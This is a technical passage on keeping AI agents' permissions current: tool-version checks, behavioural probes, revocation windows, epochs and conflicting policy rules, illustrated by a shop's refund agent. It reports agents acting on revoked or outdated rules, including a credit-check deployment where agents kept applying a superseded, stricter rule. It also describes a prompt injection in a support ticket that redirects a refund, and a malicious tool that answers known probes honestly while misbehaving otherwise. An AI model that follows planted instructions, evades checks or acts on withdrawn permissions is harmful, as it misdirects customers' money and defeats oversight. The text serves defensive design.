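actual effects ⊆ predicted effects ⊆ approved effects

A profile is a reviewed model that predicts one tool's effects from its arguments. Software checks that the predicted effects fit within what the user approved, but it relies on human reviewers to judge whether the profile predicts every relevant effect.

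The researchers compared this design with simpler policies, using six calls that an agent had prepared under GitHub version 1.4.0. Three explicitly specified a private repository, and three omitted that argument. Version 1.4.0 was then retired, leaving only version 1.3.0.

| Policy | Explicitly private calls completed | Calls with the argument omitted completed | Public repositories requested |
|---|---|---|---|
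| Pin the exact version | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 0 |
| Refuse the other release | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 0 |
| Allow the other release | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 3 |
| Check each call's effect | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 0 |

Exact pinning was just as safe, but it required new approval for all six calls instead of three. For a shop with a handful of waiting refunds, asking for approval again may be easier than maintaining profiles. The researchers wrote profiles for only four tools. These profiles handled 29 of 32 selected releases unchanged, and a person had to review the other three because the source code had moved.

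Stating every important argument is an easier precaution, and in the GitHub tests `private: true` had the same meaning in both versions. But the older Azure release did not read the network option, so an explicit request to disable public access would have had no effect.

### Changes behind an unchanged version number

A version number identifies a package, but the package may rely on other software and online services that change separately. In *ProbeID*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) recorded how 59 read-only tools on 16 published MCP servers responded to a set of test inputs, then sent the same inputs eleven more times over eleven weeks. The responses of seven tools changed by more than their normal variation, although every server's recorded version stayed the same.

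The seven tools drifted for different reasons. Three reported the weather or air quality, so their answers should change. Another three drifted after the researchers reinstalled the servers at the same versions. The installer apparently fetched a different release of a library that checks inputs, which changed the wording of the tools' error messages. The seventh recommended pages from Amazon's cloud documentation. The distance between its answers and the original ones rose from 0.10 after one day to the maximum of 1.00 by day 55, while two other tools on the same server did not change.

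Chen and colleagues found no sign of malice in any of the seven cases, and a reworded error message would hardly require a policy change. The result matters because the pins did not flag any of these cases. Pinning the installed package would also not reveal a change in a payment provider's online service.

ProbeID, their proposed check, stores a trusted tool's answers to as many as 512 probes when the company first admits the tool. It removes details that always vary, such as timestamps. Later it secretly picks *m* of the probes, sends them again and averages the differences:

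distance = (1/*m*) × Σ *d*(current answer, stored answer)

Here *d* runs from 0 for identical answers to 1 for completely different ones. If the average exceeds a threshold, the gateway refuses to use the tool. The probes need to be secret because a malicious server that predicted them could answer them correctly and misbehave on everything else.

Random probes easily miss rare changes. If a tool behaves differently on a fraction φ of its inputs, the chance that at least one of *m* independent probes hits one of them is 1 − (1 − φ)<sup>*m*</sup>. If one input in twenty is affected, 32 probes have about an 81 per cent chance. Even when a probe does hit one, a single different answer may not raise the average above the threshold. In a separate test with the full set of probes, changes to one input in twenty went undetected on 14 of 22 tools.

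The researchers also tried ProbeID with a working agent on 16 tasks, after replacing some of the agent's tools with versions that returned wrong values. Wrong values reached the agent in 15 tasks without ProbeID and in 9 with it. ProbeID never refused a genuine tool. The remaining errors came from two tools whose probes did not test the altered behaviour, so more probes of the same kind would not have helped. The benchmark scored every task a success with or without the wrong values, so a company watching only completion rates would not have noticed them.

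Refunds are harder to probe than weather reports because each probe would pay out money. For tools that change something, Chen and colleagues recommend using a test copy that starts from the same state each time, or an endpoint that simulates the action. In their experiment with a counter, the check could not recognise the genuine tool when it reused one running copy, but recognised it in all 30 trials with fresh copies. The shop would also need to know that the test copy behaves like the live one. The probes would not detect a provider that sent money to the wrong account but still answered "refund complete".

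### A refund tool that gains a destination account

Suppose a support ticket contains a planted instruction to pay the $80 kettle refund into a stranger's account, and the shop's agent follows it. The order belongs to the customer and the amount is below $200, so the old rule allows the call. The table compares how the remedies handle this update and a later one that changes the default destination for refunds.

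| Remedy | A new destination argument | A new default destination | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pinning the schema | Blocks it until somebody reviews it | Misses a default that the schema does not state | A review of every schema change |
| Widening check | Blocks it if the old schema rejected undeclared fields | Misses a default that the schema does not state | Fewer reviews, but a more complicated checker |
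| Tying calls to implementations | Does nothing about new calls | Stops a waiting call from acquiring the new effect | Control over deployment and a record of every version |
| Behavioural probes | May miss it, because stored probes do not use the argument | Finds it if the answer names the account | A realistic test copy |
| Joint release of schema and policy | Brings a rule into force with the argument | Covers it if the owner knows about it | Coordination between teams |

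For a single refund tool, I would not be the one to say that a complicated checker is worth it.

Pinning the input schema is simpler, and a payments API probably changes rarely enough for a person to review each update. The widening check makes more sense for a company with hundreds of tools, where reviewers would soon stop reading the updates. Either way, the gateway should reject any argument that is not in the approved schema, so that the agent cannot use `destination_account` until somebody has decided who may set it.

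That decision needs a new rule as well as an approval. The shop could add this one:

```
forbid (
  principal == Agent::"support-agent",
  action == Action::"issue_refund",
  resource is Order
)
unless {
  context has destination_account &&
  context.destination_account == resource.original_account
};
```

The rule blocks the support agent's refunds unless the call names the account that paid for the order as the destination. It also blocks calls that omit the destination, so a change in the default destination cannot redirect the money. The gateway has to copy the destination from the call into the context, and the original account must come from the order database, not the model.

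If the rule takes effect before the new schema, it blocks every refund, because the old tool has no destination argument. If the schema takes effect first and the gateway does not hold it back, the agent can send refunds to any destination until the rule takes effect. The payments team should therefore release the schema and the rule together.

Someone has to be responsible for that release, and in the design that Millstone describes, the natural choice is the data owner, who already sets the limits for every agent. The connector keeps the schema and its translation into policy terms in one place, and no rule can refer to an argument that the connector omits. The design also includes software that finds policy settings that refer to fields missing from the schema. The shop also needs a check for arguments in the schema that no rule mentions.

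Kim and Kang record the tool and policy versions together in a signed manifest, which lists fingerprints of the tool's description, program and configuration along with a sequence number for the policy. A change to any of these creates a new version that the company must register before the gateway will use it. The manifest covers only what the operator thinks to list. None of these studies measured whether joint releases reduce mistakes in practice, so the case for them rests on the timing problem.

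If an outside firm runs the payments API, the shop cannot control when it changes. The shop can still pin the schema at its gateway, state the destination in every call and check each night that the refunds in the payments log went to the original cards. This check would find a misdirected refund only after the money had gone, but it would work even if the firm changed the API without changing the schema or version number. A new rule protects the shop only once every decision point has stopped using the old policy and any stored decisions based on it.

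## When an old policy or permission stays in force

Suppose the shop's fraud team discovers at 10:00 that somebody is collecting refunds with fake tickets, and decides to withdraw the support agent's permission to issue refunds. The new rule takes a minute to write, but the agent can keep issuing refunds until every component that relies on the old permission stops using it.

The decision has to pass through several stages:

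1. A manager approves the new rule.
2. The policy administration point publishes it as a new version of the policy.
3. Each decision point downloads the new version, usually the next time it checks for one.
4. The gateway discards its cached answers, the earlier decisions that it reuses to save time.
5. The tokens that the agent already holds expire. A token is a signed, temporary credential, and a server that accepts it may not consult a decision point again.
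6. The agent drops the actions it planned under the old rule, or something checks them again.

Publication is easier if the rules are in one place. *OpenAgentFlow* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) keeps the policy outside the agents, so a new rule takes effect without anyone editing each agent's prompt or software. A company that has written its refund limit into five prompts has to find and edit all five to change it. But a central policy shortens only this second stage, and the longest delays usually come later.

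### The exposure window

The exposure window runs from the decision to withdraw a right until the last moment an action can still rely on it. Suppose the shop's decision points check for a new policy every 60 seconds, and the gateway reuses a decision for up to 300 seconds.

These delays add up. A decision point that checked for updates just before the new policy was published keeps applying the old one for almost 60 seconds. If it returns "allow" at the end of that time, the gateway can reuse the result for another 300 seconds, so the last refund may go out almost 360 seconds after publication.

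Parallel routes work differently. The agent needs only one route that still works, so the slowest route to close determines the window. Along a single route, however, a refund may have to pass several checks, and the first of them to apply the new rule stops it. If *D*(*c*) is the total delay before check *c* applies the new rule, then:

window = max over routes *r* of ( min over checks *c* on *r* of *D*(*c*) )

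Suppose the shop also has a server for bulk refunds, which the agent calls with a token that lasts an hour. The login system checks the policy when it issues the token, but the server checks only the token. The table shows the worst case on each path for an agent that makes two refund calls a second because a script is feeding it tickets.

| What still allows the refund | Longest delay after publication | Calls allowed |
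|---|---|---|
| A decision point with the old policy | 60 s | 120 |
| A cached answer at the gateway | 60 + 300 = 360 s | 720 |
| A token issued just before publication | 3,600 s | 7,200 |
| A token issued on the strength of a cached answer | 60 + 300 + 3,600 = 3,960 s | 7,920 |

The shop's window is therefore 66 minutes, and at $80 a refund the agent could pay out $633,600. Removing the gateway's cache would shorten the window by only five minutes. If bulk refunds also went through the gateway, the window would shrink to six minutes, because the gateway would reject them even while the token was valid.

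Typical delays are shorter. A decision point that checks every minute is on average 30 seconds behind. The gateway's cache also matters less if it stores answers to exact requests, because an "allow" for order 1182 can't be reused for order 1183. The figure of 720 applies if the gateway stores a general answer, such as "the support agent may issue refunds".

The manager must approve the change before any of these delays begin, so a slow approval holds up every route equally. If the manager takes half an hour to sign, the agent can make another 3,600 calls, five times as many as the polling and cache delays allow together. A company that measures only its technical delays will underestimate how many calls an agent can make before the change takes effect.

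Agents' speed makes these ordinary delays harmful. In *The Bureaucracy of Speed*, Parakhin (2026) compares a person who makes about one request a second with software that makes 10,000. A 60-second delay allows 60 unauthorised requests from the person and 600,000 from the software.

### Actions planned under the old policy

An agent that read a policy at 9:55 may still be following it at 10:05, after the policy has changed. Zhang, Lyu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Deny Without Disabling*. Teams of two, four or eight model agents handled an action whose permission had been reversed, either from "allow" to "deny" or from "deny" to "allow". Each method was evaluated 240 times, and the current policy allowed the action in 120 of those evaluations.

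| How the team handled the policy | Actions that broke the current policy | Authorised actions completed |
|---|---|---|
| Acted on the cached policy | 120 of 240 | 0 of 120 |
| Reread the policy before proposing the action | 1 of 240 | 120 of 120 |
| Reread the policy, then passed a version check | 0 of 240 | 83 of 120 |

The cached policy led to the wrong result every time. The team acted when permission had been withdrawn and did nothing when it had been granted. The violation rate was 50 per cent because every permission in the test had changed, so it does not predict how often an agent in real use would break a policy. The improvement from rereading is more informative, because it required the models to apply the new policy correctly.

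The version check is ordinary software that runs between the proposal and the action. It accepts a proposal only if the proposal is tied to the current policy version and to a correct record of where it came from. It stopped the one remaining violation, but it also withheld 37 of the 120 authorised actions (about 31 per cent). The check might still be worthwhile for refunds if a person can quickly release those it withholds. For a task such as looking up delivery dates, it would probably do more harm than good.

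A second experiment tested whether an agent can recover after the check has rejected its proposal. Zhang and colleagues gave the check 240 proposals based on the old policy, and it blocked every violation. But the teams completed none of the 120 actions that the new policy authorised. In another set of runs, the researchers told the agent what was wrong and let it try once more, but it still completed none of the authorised actions. Teams that reread the policy before writing a proposal completed all 120, again without a violation.

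The shop's agent should therefore fetch the current rules before it plans a refund, and the gateway should check the version when the call arrives. Fetching the rules first keeps legitimate work going, and the check catches changes made between planning and dispatch. The scenarios were artificial. The agents also had only one chance to repair a proposal, so an improved repair procedure might do much better.

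### What a version number can miss

*Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) puts the version check in a compact form. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* attaches an epoch, a number that identifies the current state of an agent's authority, to each authorised request. For a request *q* that carries epoch ε<sub>q</sub>:

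ε<sub>q</sub> ≠ current epoch ⇒ deny *q*

The denial applies only to that request, and the agent can ask for a new authorisation under the new epoch. Besides a changed policy, the paper lists two other reasons to move to a new epoch, which are the withdrawal of an approval for one action and a change in the state of the target. A refund approved before a chargeback opened could therefore fail the test too.

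The rule works only if the enforcement point has the current epoch. In the shop, a gateway that receives version updates every 60 seconds may compare an old epoch number on the request with the same old number in its memory, find that they match, and let the refund through. The paper assumes accurate current state, and its guarantee has not been formally proved or tested experimentally across several distributed services.

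Goujon (2026), in *Agentic Architecture of Information Systems*, includes this limit in the guarantee. In his conceptual model, the enforcement point admits an action only if revocation data no older than a stated bound show that nobody has revoked its authorisation. The shop can set such a bound for refunds, and a gateway should then refuse refunds if it can't show that its data are recent enough.

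Revoking a grant higher in a delegation chain can invalidate an agent's token without changing the token's version. Suppose a support agent gets its right to issue refunds from a supervisor's account, and the shop withdraws the supervisor's own right. The agent's token still passes a version check because the token itself has not changed. *Safety Must Survive Self-Improvement* (2026) describes this problem and another in which a resource's new classification exceeds the token's clearance. The gateway has to check the whole chain and the resource, or the system has to issue a new version of everything that depends on the change.

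Agents can also retrieve outdated rules from memory, since many store facts between sessions and look them up when they seem relevant. *Revoked but Still Authoritative* (2026) marked stored facts as revoked in five memory systems and found that each system still gave the agent revoked facts in some cases. Ordinary searches returned revoked policies, which led agents to take unsafe actions even when the prompt explicitly prohibited those actions.

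Querying the memory a second time did not help, because both answers came from the same store. The agent could also write the old rule back as a new memory. The study's remedy is a guard between the agent and its memory, which withholds facts that it can identify as revoked or as contradicting their replacement. A single search setting could make one of the two systems that behaved alike safe or unsafe, so checking the configuration is the easiest first step.

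An old refund rule in the agent's memory matters less to the shop if the gateway decides every call, because the gateway will refuse refunds that the agent can no longer issue. The opposite error, remembering a ban that the shop has since lifted, is harder to notice because the agent may tell customers that refunds are impossible and never make a call for the gateway to log.

### The superseded identity check

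A real company had this second kind of problem. *Agent Security Meets Regulatory Reality* (Guda, Kalaga and Vishnu, 2026) describes a system of agents that checked the identity of people applying for a consumer credit product. The system resolved about four in five cases on the same day, whereas the earlier process had taken two to three days.

The company's compliance team changed the policy so that applicants above a certain credit score no longer needed an extra identity check. An automatic feed delivered the new document, but a person had to approve it before the agents could use it. Until then, the agents retrieved the old version and still asked these applicants for the extra check.

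Neither the agents nor the monitoring software raised an alarm. Internal audit found the problem and treated it as a control failure, although the agents had been too strict rather than too lenient. The extra checks made the process harder for customers and raised a possible issue under US rules against unfair practices.

The cause of the delay is somewhat uncertain, because Guda and colleagues blame the approval step in one place but say elsewhere that the company introduced this step in response to the failure. The audit records are confidential, so outsiders cannot settle the question. Guda and colleagues also don't report how many customers were affected or how long the delay lasted. The paper is good evidence that an agent can apply an outdated rule unnoticed, but it provides little evidence of how much damage results.

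The old policy was still the latest approved version, so a check for that would have accepted it. Under the proposed remedy, the compliance team writes effective dates into each policy, and the system first discards every policy whose dates do not include the current date. If a newer version is awaiting approval, the system treats the old one as about to be replaced and sends the affected cases to a person.

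Suppose the shop lowers its refund limit from $200 to $100 on 1 November, but the new policy is still waiting for approval that morning. Under this remedy, a person would decide on the affected refunds until somebody approved the new version, and the gateway would not apply either limit automatically.

This avoids applying an old rule without putting an unapproved one into force, but it lengthens the queue for human review. In the credit deployment, about one case in five already went to human review, which could take up to a week. A change that affected most applicants could overwhelm the reviewers, so the company would need to approve important policies before their effective date. The dates must also be correct, because a wrong one can now suspend a rule that should still apply.

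### Shorter tokens and pushed notices

The one-hour token accounts for most of the shop's exposure window, so shortening it helps most. A five-minute token would allow 600 calls after it is issued, instead of 7,200. The agent would have to renew it twelve times an hour, and the login system would have to check the current policy at each renewal. Some platforms set a minimum lifetime. The AWS credentials in He and Yu's broker last at least 15 minutes, long enough for 1,800 calls at the shop's rate.

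A token can also expire after a set number of uses. Parakhin, an engineer at the identity company Okta, compares this with three strategies based on time. In the formulas below, *v* is the number of calls per unit of time. The last column applies the formulas to the shop, assuming notices arrive in five seconds and checks run every minute.

| Strategy | Most calls after revocation | Parakhin's simulation, 100 calls per time step | The shop, 2 calls a second |
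|---|---|---|---|
| Notify every holder | *v* × delivery time | 500 | 10 |
| Check the token's status periodically | *v* × (delivery time + checking delay) | 2,400 | 130 |
| Wait for the token to expire | *v* × lifetime | 6,000 | 7,200 |
| Limit the token to *n* calls | *n* | 50 | 50 |

The call limit is the only one of these bounds that does not grow with the agent's speed. But it is weak for a slow agent, because a 50-call token lasts 50 minutes at one call a minute. The shop could set both a call limit and a time limit, and let the token expire at whichever comes first.

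Every renewal takes time, and Parakhin puts the overhead at 2 to 10 per cent. The limit also applies to each token separately, so four helper agents allowed 50 calls each could make 200 in total. The simulation uses the same assumptions as the formulas, so its results confirm the arithmetic but do not show how a real login system would behave under load.

With pushed notices, a service does not have to wait for a token to expire before rejecting it. The Continuous Access Evaluation Profile (CAEP), an OpenID Foundation standard, defines the messages for this. When the shop ends the agent's session, the login system sends a signed "session revoked" event to every subscribed service. The bulk-refund server can then reject the agent's token immediately, even if the token has 50 minutes left.

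CAEP standardises the notice but leaves the reaction to the service that receives it. If a payments firm does not subscribe, or if a notice gets lost, the token works until it expires. Pushed events therefore reduce the usual delay, but the token's lifetime still limits the worst case, so the shop should shorten that too.

Delegation can also keep an old permission in force. Some tokens let the holder create a narrower token for another agent without contacting the login system, so the login system has no list of the tokens it would need to revoke. According to Parakhin, the OpenID Foundation calls revocation in such delegation chains "largely unsolved". A company that needs to withdraw rights quickly should have its agents request each delegated token from the login system.

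### Changing every cache together

A company could instead complete a policy change only after every cache has been cleared. *ARCADE* (Yelisetty, Sural and Nagarakatte, 2026) presents a system that does this for the databases MySQL and PostgreSQL, though it is not specific to agents. The system adds an external decision point that uses Cedar, the policy language of the shop's rules, and each database caches the decisions it receives.

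When an administrator changes the policy, the decision point proceeds as follows.

1. It checks the new policy against the schema, which lists the kinds of user and data that a rule may mention.
2. It takes a lock, so that no other change can happen at the same time.
3. It makes the change and tells every registered database to clear its cache.
4. It waits for each database to confirm.
5. If all of them confirm, it releases the lock. If any does not, it reverses the policy change.

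Clearing a cache can be very quick. In PostgreSQL, the system writes the reset time to shared memory, and the database ignores every answer stored before then. The decision point held the lock for less than 5 milliseconds on average, but all the components ran on one machine. Databases in several countries would take longer to confirm the reset.

The reversal keeps the databases consistent with each other, but it can also undo a revocation. Suppose the shop has ten databases and one has lost its network connection. The attempt to withdraw the agent's rights fails on that one, so the decision point restores the old permission on the other nine. No cache is formally out of date, because the policy has not changed, but the agent can still do everything the fraud team wanted to stop.

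Yelisetty and colleagues acknowledge the loss of availability and offer a second mode, in which the change goes ahead and some caches may stay outdated for a limited time. That mode suits an emergency ban much better. The shop could apply the ban to the nine databases at once and cut off the agent's access to the tenth by other means. Reversing a relaxation, such as a higher refund limit, does little harm because the stricter rule stays in force.

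ARCADE also cannot withdraw permissions that the database itself grants. The database queries the external decision point only after its own permission system has refused a request. If an administrator once gave the support agent's account direct access to a table, a new Cedar prohibition does not remove that access, even after the caches clear. The administrator also has to revoke the old grant in the database.

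### A faster path for restrictions

The shop could publish restrictions, such as the fraud team's ban, immediately and review them afterwards, because a mistaken ban only inconveniences customers. It could require approval before a higher refund limit or any other expanded permission takes effect, since a mistake there can lead the shop to pay out money it shouldn't.

It then needs a reliable test for a restriction. Let *A* be the set of requests that the current policy allows and *A*′ the set that the new one would allow. The change is a pure restriction if:

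*A*′ ⊆ *A*

Under deny-overrides, adding a forbid rule always meets this condition, because a prohibition can only remove requests from the allowed set. The simplest fast path therefore accepts only new forbid rules. An edited rule needs more care, since it may lower the refund limit but also drop the condition about the customer. Cedar leaves out features such as recursion so that programs can analyse its policies. Such a program could compare the sets of requests allowed before and after the edit.

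A policy change released through a slower path can undo one released through a faster path. Suppose that at 9:30 a manager approves a draft that raises the refund limit to $400, for release at 11:00. At 10:00 the fraud team publishes its ban. If the draft is a complete copy of the 9:30 policy with the new limit, releasing it will remove the ban.

Policy epochs can prevent this. *A Deterministic Security Runtime for LLM Agents on MPI and Batch-Scheduled HPC* (2026), a design for agents on supercomputers, ties each administrator's approval to the epoch in which it was given. Publishing a new policy starts a new epoch and invalidates every earlier approval. In the shop, the ban would start epoch 42, and the manager's approval from epoch 41 would no longer be enough to release the draft. Somebody would have to reconsider the higher limit in light of the ban.

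The same design gives each running process a lease, a temporary right to act under one epoch. When the epoch changes, the decision service refuses the process until it renews its lease. This stops processes from acting on old permissions, but it also interrupts processes that the change does not affect. If the shop corrected a rule about delivery dates, every agent would have to renew its lease.

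Narrower epochs cause less disruption. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* uses a separate epoch for each pair of principal and actor, such as a customer and her agent. The shop could then change one agent's rights without interrupting the others, but it would have more numbers to keep up to date. To return to an older policy later, the shop should publish the old text under a new number so that gateways don't treat it as a late copy of a withdrawn policy.

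With a fast path for restrictions, somebody who takes over a fraud analyst's account could stop every refund in the shop. The fast path would also not have helped the credit applicants, because their policy change removed a check. Companies that speed up only restrictions should still set a deadline for approving other policy changes.

### Fresh answers where they matter

Few companies need a current policy decision for every action. *Provable Compliance* (2026), a protocol for checking transactions against legal and company rules, bases the permitted age of the data on the action's risk. A low-risk action may use a recent signed snapshot, while a high-risk one may require a live check at the source. The shop could let the agent use a five-minute-old decision to look up delivery dates but require a fresh one before each refund. Refunds would become slightly slower, and an outage at the decision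 point would affect them first.

The protocol also limits what a change affects. A confirmed sanction may block one person immediately, while an expired professional licence blocks only the activity that needs the licence. Similarly, a chargeback on order 1182 should invalidate only the cached answers about that order. To do this, the gateway must record which facts each answer depended on, and a mistake in that record would leave an outdated answer in use.

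Google's authorisation system, Zanzibar, deals with a related problem, in which changes reach a server out of order. Suppose the shop removes a contractor from a folder and then puts a confidential file in that folder. If the server that checks access has the new file but an old copy of the permissions, the contractor can read the file.

Zanzibar prevents this with a consistency token, which Google calls a zookie. When an application saves a new version of some content, it gets a token that marks a point in time and stores it with the content. Later, it sends the token along with each access check. If *z* is the time in the token and *s* is the time of the permission data that the system uses, then the system must ensure:

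*s* ≥ *z*

The contractor's removal came before the new file, so any permission data recent enough for the file also include the removal. Each server therefore needs permissions at least as new as the content, but not necessarily the newest.

In the shop, the payments system could store such a token with order 1182 when a chargeback opens. The gateway would then have to use data at least as recent as the token to decide on a refund. But the token does not help if the shop withdraws the agent's rights after the last change to the order. The permission data can be recent enough for the token and still predate the withdrawal, so the shop also needs to limit how old the data can be. Every application must store the tokens and send them correctly, which is a lot of work for a company with older systems.

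### Rules that outlive their purpose

Some old rules stay in force because nobody decides to withdraw them. Suppose the shop raises its refund limit to $400 after Christmas, when many customers return gifts. Everyone is then busy with other work and nobody lowers the limit, so in June the agent can still refund $400. Every component has the current policy, so no cache or version check will find the problem.

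An expiry date in the rule deals with this:

```
permit (
  principal == Agent::"support-agent",
  action == Action::"issue_refund",
  resource is Order
)
when {
  context.amount <= 400 &&
  resource.customer == context.customer &&
  context.now >= datetime("2026-12-26") &&
  context.now < datetime("2027-01-16")
};
```

On 16 January the rule stops matching, and the ordinary $200 limit applies again. Nobody has to publish an update, because every decision point already has the expiry date. The gateway must take the time from its own clock, not from the agent, and it must not reuse a cached "allow" beyond that date. Otherwise an "allow" cached just before midnight would still permit $400 refunds for another five minutes.

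Expiry dates are safer on permissions than on prohibitions because people complain about a wrong refusal but rarely notice a wrong permission. Saltzer and Schroeder gave the same reason for default deny. If the fraud team's emergency ban expired after a week, the agent could start paying fake tickets again on the eighth day. A ban should instead have a review date and stay in force until somebody removes it.

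At scheduled reviews, reviewers can use the gateway's log to find permissions that no request has matched for several months. These are good candidates for removal, though the Christmas rule would also look unused every autumn. Prohibitions are harder to judge this way. The chargeback rule might match only twice a year and still be worth keeping, so the reviewer needs to know why it exists. Each rule should have a named owner and a recorded reason.

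In the credit deployment that Guda and colleagues describe, access reviews found permissions on the agents' service accounts that no role could justify. The agents had received broad production accounts because the company's access management system treated every user as an employee with a job description. Nobody had misused the extra permissions, but an attacker could have used them.

Getting people to do the reviews properly is difficult. A manager who receives 400 rules every quarter will be tempted to approve them all. The shop could review the rules on refunds every month and those on delivery dates once a year, and let any permission lapse if its owner does not renew it. Lapses would occasionally stop legitimate work, but they would also leave fewer rules that a new one might contradict.

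## How separately written rules come to contradict one another

The shop began with two refund rules. Its teams have since added a rule about destination accounts, a higher limit for the weeks after Christmas and an emergency ban, all for one tool and one agent. Each rule made sense to the people who wrote it. A company has a policy explosion when it has so many separately written rules that nobody can tell what they allow together.

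### Why the number of rules keeps growing

Companies have many reasons to add rules and few to remove them. They add permissions for a new agent, limits for a new tool, and consumer-law requirements when they expand to a new country. After a costly mistake, someone writes a prohibition to prevent a repeat. When the prohibition blocks an important customer, someone else writes an exception.

Removing a rule is riskier for an analyst than leaving it in place. If she deletes an old prohibition and fraud then rises, she will have to explain the deletion, but nobody is likely to ask why she kept a useless rule. Most rules will therefore stay unless removing them is part of somebody's job.

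Rules also pile up because several groups can write them. *Deontic Policies for Runtime Governance of Agentic AI Systems* (Joshi, Finin and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an organisation that forbids the export of any dataset, a project that permits its members to export one, and a regulatory override that permits export in response to a subpoena. All three rules can apply to the same export. Responsibility is often split too. In financial firms, according to Joshi and colleagues, the product team may own the model, the engineering team the infrastructure, and the compliance team the policy.

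Copying multiplies rules even faster. *ARBAC Policy for a Large Multi-National Bank* (2011) describes a bank with 18 branches, each with the same 33 roles (named bundles of permissions), for a total of 594. Security engineers call this role explosion. To change what one kind of manager may do, the bank has to make the same edit 18 times, and any branch it misses will follow a different rule. If the shop wrote one rule for each combination of three agents, five tools and four countries, it would have 60 rules, and a fifth country would add 15 more.

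Many rules are never added to the gateway. Nguy (2026), in *Which Rules Matter Now?*, points out that one proposed action can fall under several sets of rules, many of which exist only in ordinary prose. The shop might keep its refund limit in Cedar, its approval rule in a finance manual and its promise about refund times on its website, so a program that analysed the Cedar policy would find only the limit.

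### From 300 rules to 44,850 pairs

Suppose 12 teams write 25 rules each, which makes 300 rules. To look for contradictions, a reviewer could compare every rule with every other. For *n* rules, the number of pairs is:

*n*(*n* − 1)/2 = 300 × 299/2 = 44,850

Each of the 12 teams could check the 300 pairs among its own 25 rules, but together they would cover only 3,600 of the 44,850 pairs. The other 41,250, or 92 per cent, involve rules from two teams. At one minute a pair, checking every pair would take about 750 hours, or nearly 19 working weeks. A thirteenth team with 25 rules would increase the number of rules by 8 per cent and the number of pairs by 17 per cent.

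Most pairs of rules cannot conflict because they never apply to the same request, as with a rule about refunds and a rule about delivery dates. Mason (2026), in *Arbiter*, divided a coding agent's instructions into 56 blocks and looked for five kinds of interference between them. Comparing every block with every other for each kind would have taken about 15,680 evaluations. Filtering by topic and type of instruction left 100 to 200 relevant pairs.

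The filter has to recognise when two rules concern the same thing. If the finance team writes about "payments" and the sales team about "refunds", a filter that does not classify refunds as payments will wrongly discard that pair of rules.

Even a perfect review of all 44,850 pairs of rules would miss contradictions that arise only among three or more rules. The same 300 rules form 4,455,100 groups of three.

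### Faults in a set of refund rules

*Detecting Incompleteness, Conflicting and Unreachability XACML Policies using Answer Set Programming* (2015) gives a formal definition of a conflict. Rules *R* and *R*′ conflict if some request *q* exists for which one returns "permit" and the other "deny":

∃*q* : *R*(*q*) = permit ∧ *R*′(*q*) = deny

The shop's original two rules conflict in this sense, because both match an $80 refund on an order with an open chargeback. The fraud team created that conflict deliberately by writing its prohibition as an exception to the permission, so a company can't treat every conflict as a mistake. It also can't rely on error messages to find conflicts, because the combining algorithm always turns the two results into one decision.

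The table gives an example of each of five faults.

| Fault | Example in the shop | Result |
|---|---|---|
| A permission that a prohibition always defeats | Sales permits refunds on gift cards up to $50, but finance forbids all refunds on gift cards | The permission never takes effect |
| A redundant rule | One team permits refunds up to $100, and another already permits them up to $200 under the same conditions | Deleting the $100 rule would change nothing today |
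| A result that depends on evaluation order | One rule deducts a $10 return fee, and another refuses refunds above $200 | A $205 refund goes through only if the system deducts the fee first |
| An accidental permission | Logistics permits refunds on parcels lost in transit and sets no limit on the amount | The agent can refund $900 |
| A set that no action can satisfy | Three teams write rules about approval, automation and speed | Nothing the shop can do with a valid €30 refund follows all three |

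*Conflict-Free Policy Languages for Probabilistic ML Predicates* (2026) calls the gift-card fault structural shadowing, because one rule permanently hides another. Two prohibitions can also jointly hide a permission. Suppose finance forbids refunds on gift cards sold online, and the retail team forbids refunds on those sold in shops. Neither prohibition covers every gift card, so checking the rules in pairs would find only partial overlaps, but together they prevent the sales team's permission from ever applying.

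A redundant permission is harmless until someone changes the rule that makes it redundant. If the shop lowers the $200 limit to $50 in response to fraud, the agent can still refund $100 under the forgotten rule. The team that lowered the limit would see the correct number in its own rule and have no reason to look for another rule.

The order of permissions and prohibitions matters under first-applicable, because the decision point stops at the first rule that matches, but not under deny-overrides, where any matching prohibition overrides the permissions. The return fee is a problem under both conventions because one rule changes the amount that another rule tests.

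The accidental permission comes from a common misreading. The condition `context.amount <= 200` in the shop's original permission limits only the refunds permitted by that rule, but it looks like a limit on all refunds. The logistics team may have left an amount limit out of its own rule because the carrier compensates the shop for lost parcels. Any request that matches the logistics team's rule is allowed, even if it doesn't match the original permission.

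Permissions for different actions can also combine. Suppose a third team lets the agent mark parcels as lost. The agent can then mark a delivered parcel as lost and refund it. Comparing rules that match the same request would not reveal this, because the agent makes two separate requests and each is allowed.

### A €30 refund that three teams make impossible

Suppose the shop opens a European branch, where only the support agent can pay refunds. Three teams write rules for it:

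- Finance requires a person to approve every payment that an agent makes.
- Operations requires any refund under €50 to be automatic, with no person involved in the payment.
- Customer service requires the shop to pay every valid refund within a day.

A customer then makes a valid claim for €30. The table shows what the shop can do.

| Outcome | Finance's rule | Operations' rule | Customer service's rule |
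|---|---|---|---|
| Pay within a day without approval | Broken | Met | Met |
| Pay within a day after a person approves | Met | Broken | Met |
| Do not pay | Met | Met | Broken |

Paying after the deadline does not help, because it breaks the customer-service rule and one of the other two as well.

Any two of the rules are compatible. The shop can satisfy finance and customer service by having a person approve the refund that afternoon. It can satisfy operations and customer service by paying at once. It can satisfy finance and operations by never paying, because those rules govern how a payment is made but do not require one.

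The contradiction is easier to see in symbols. Let *p* mean that the agent pays the refund within a day, and *h* that a person approves it. For this claim, the rules become:

- finance: *p* → *h*
- operations: *p* → ¬*h*
- customer service: *p*

Customer service requires *p*. Finance's rule then gives *h*, and operations' rule gives ¬*h*, which cannot both be true.

This depends on how the teams meant their rules. If operations meant that the shop must pay every refund under €50 automatically, its rule already contradicts finance's, and anyone comparing the two would find the problem. If the shop let an ordinary script pay small refunds, finance's rule would not apply, because it covers only payments by agents. The shop would then follow all three rules as written, though finance might object that no one had looked at a payment before it went out.

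A group of rules like this is a minimal conflict, meaning that the rules are incompatible together but removing any one of them makes the rest compatible. The term comes from *Decision Sufficiency of Learned Representation Interfaces for Safe Generative Control* (2026), a paper on a different problem, how much information a system needs to choose a safe response. The paper proves that with *m* options, a minimal conflict has at most *m* members.

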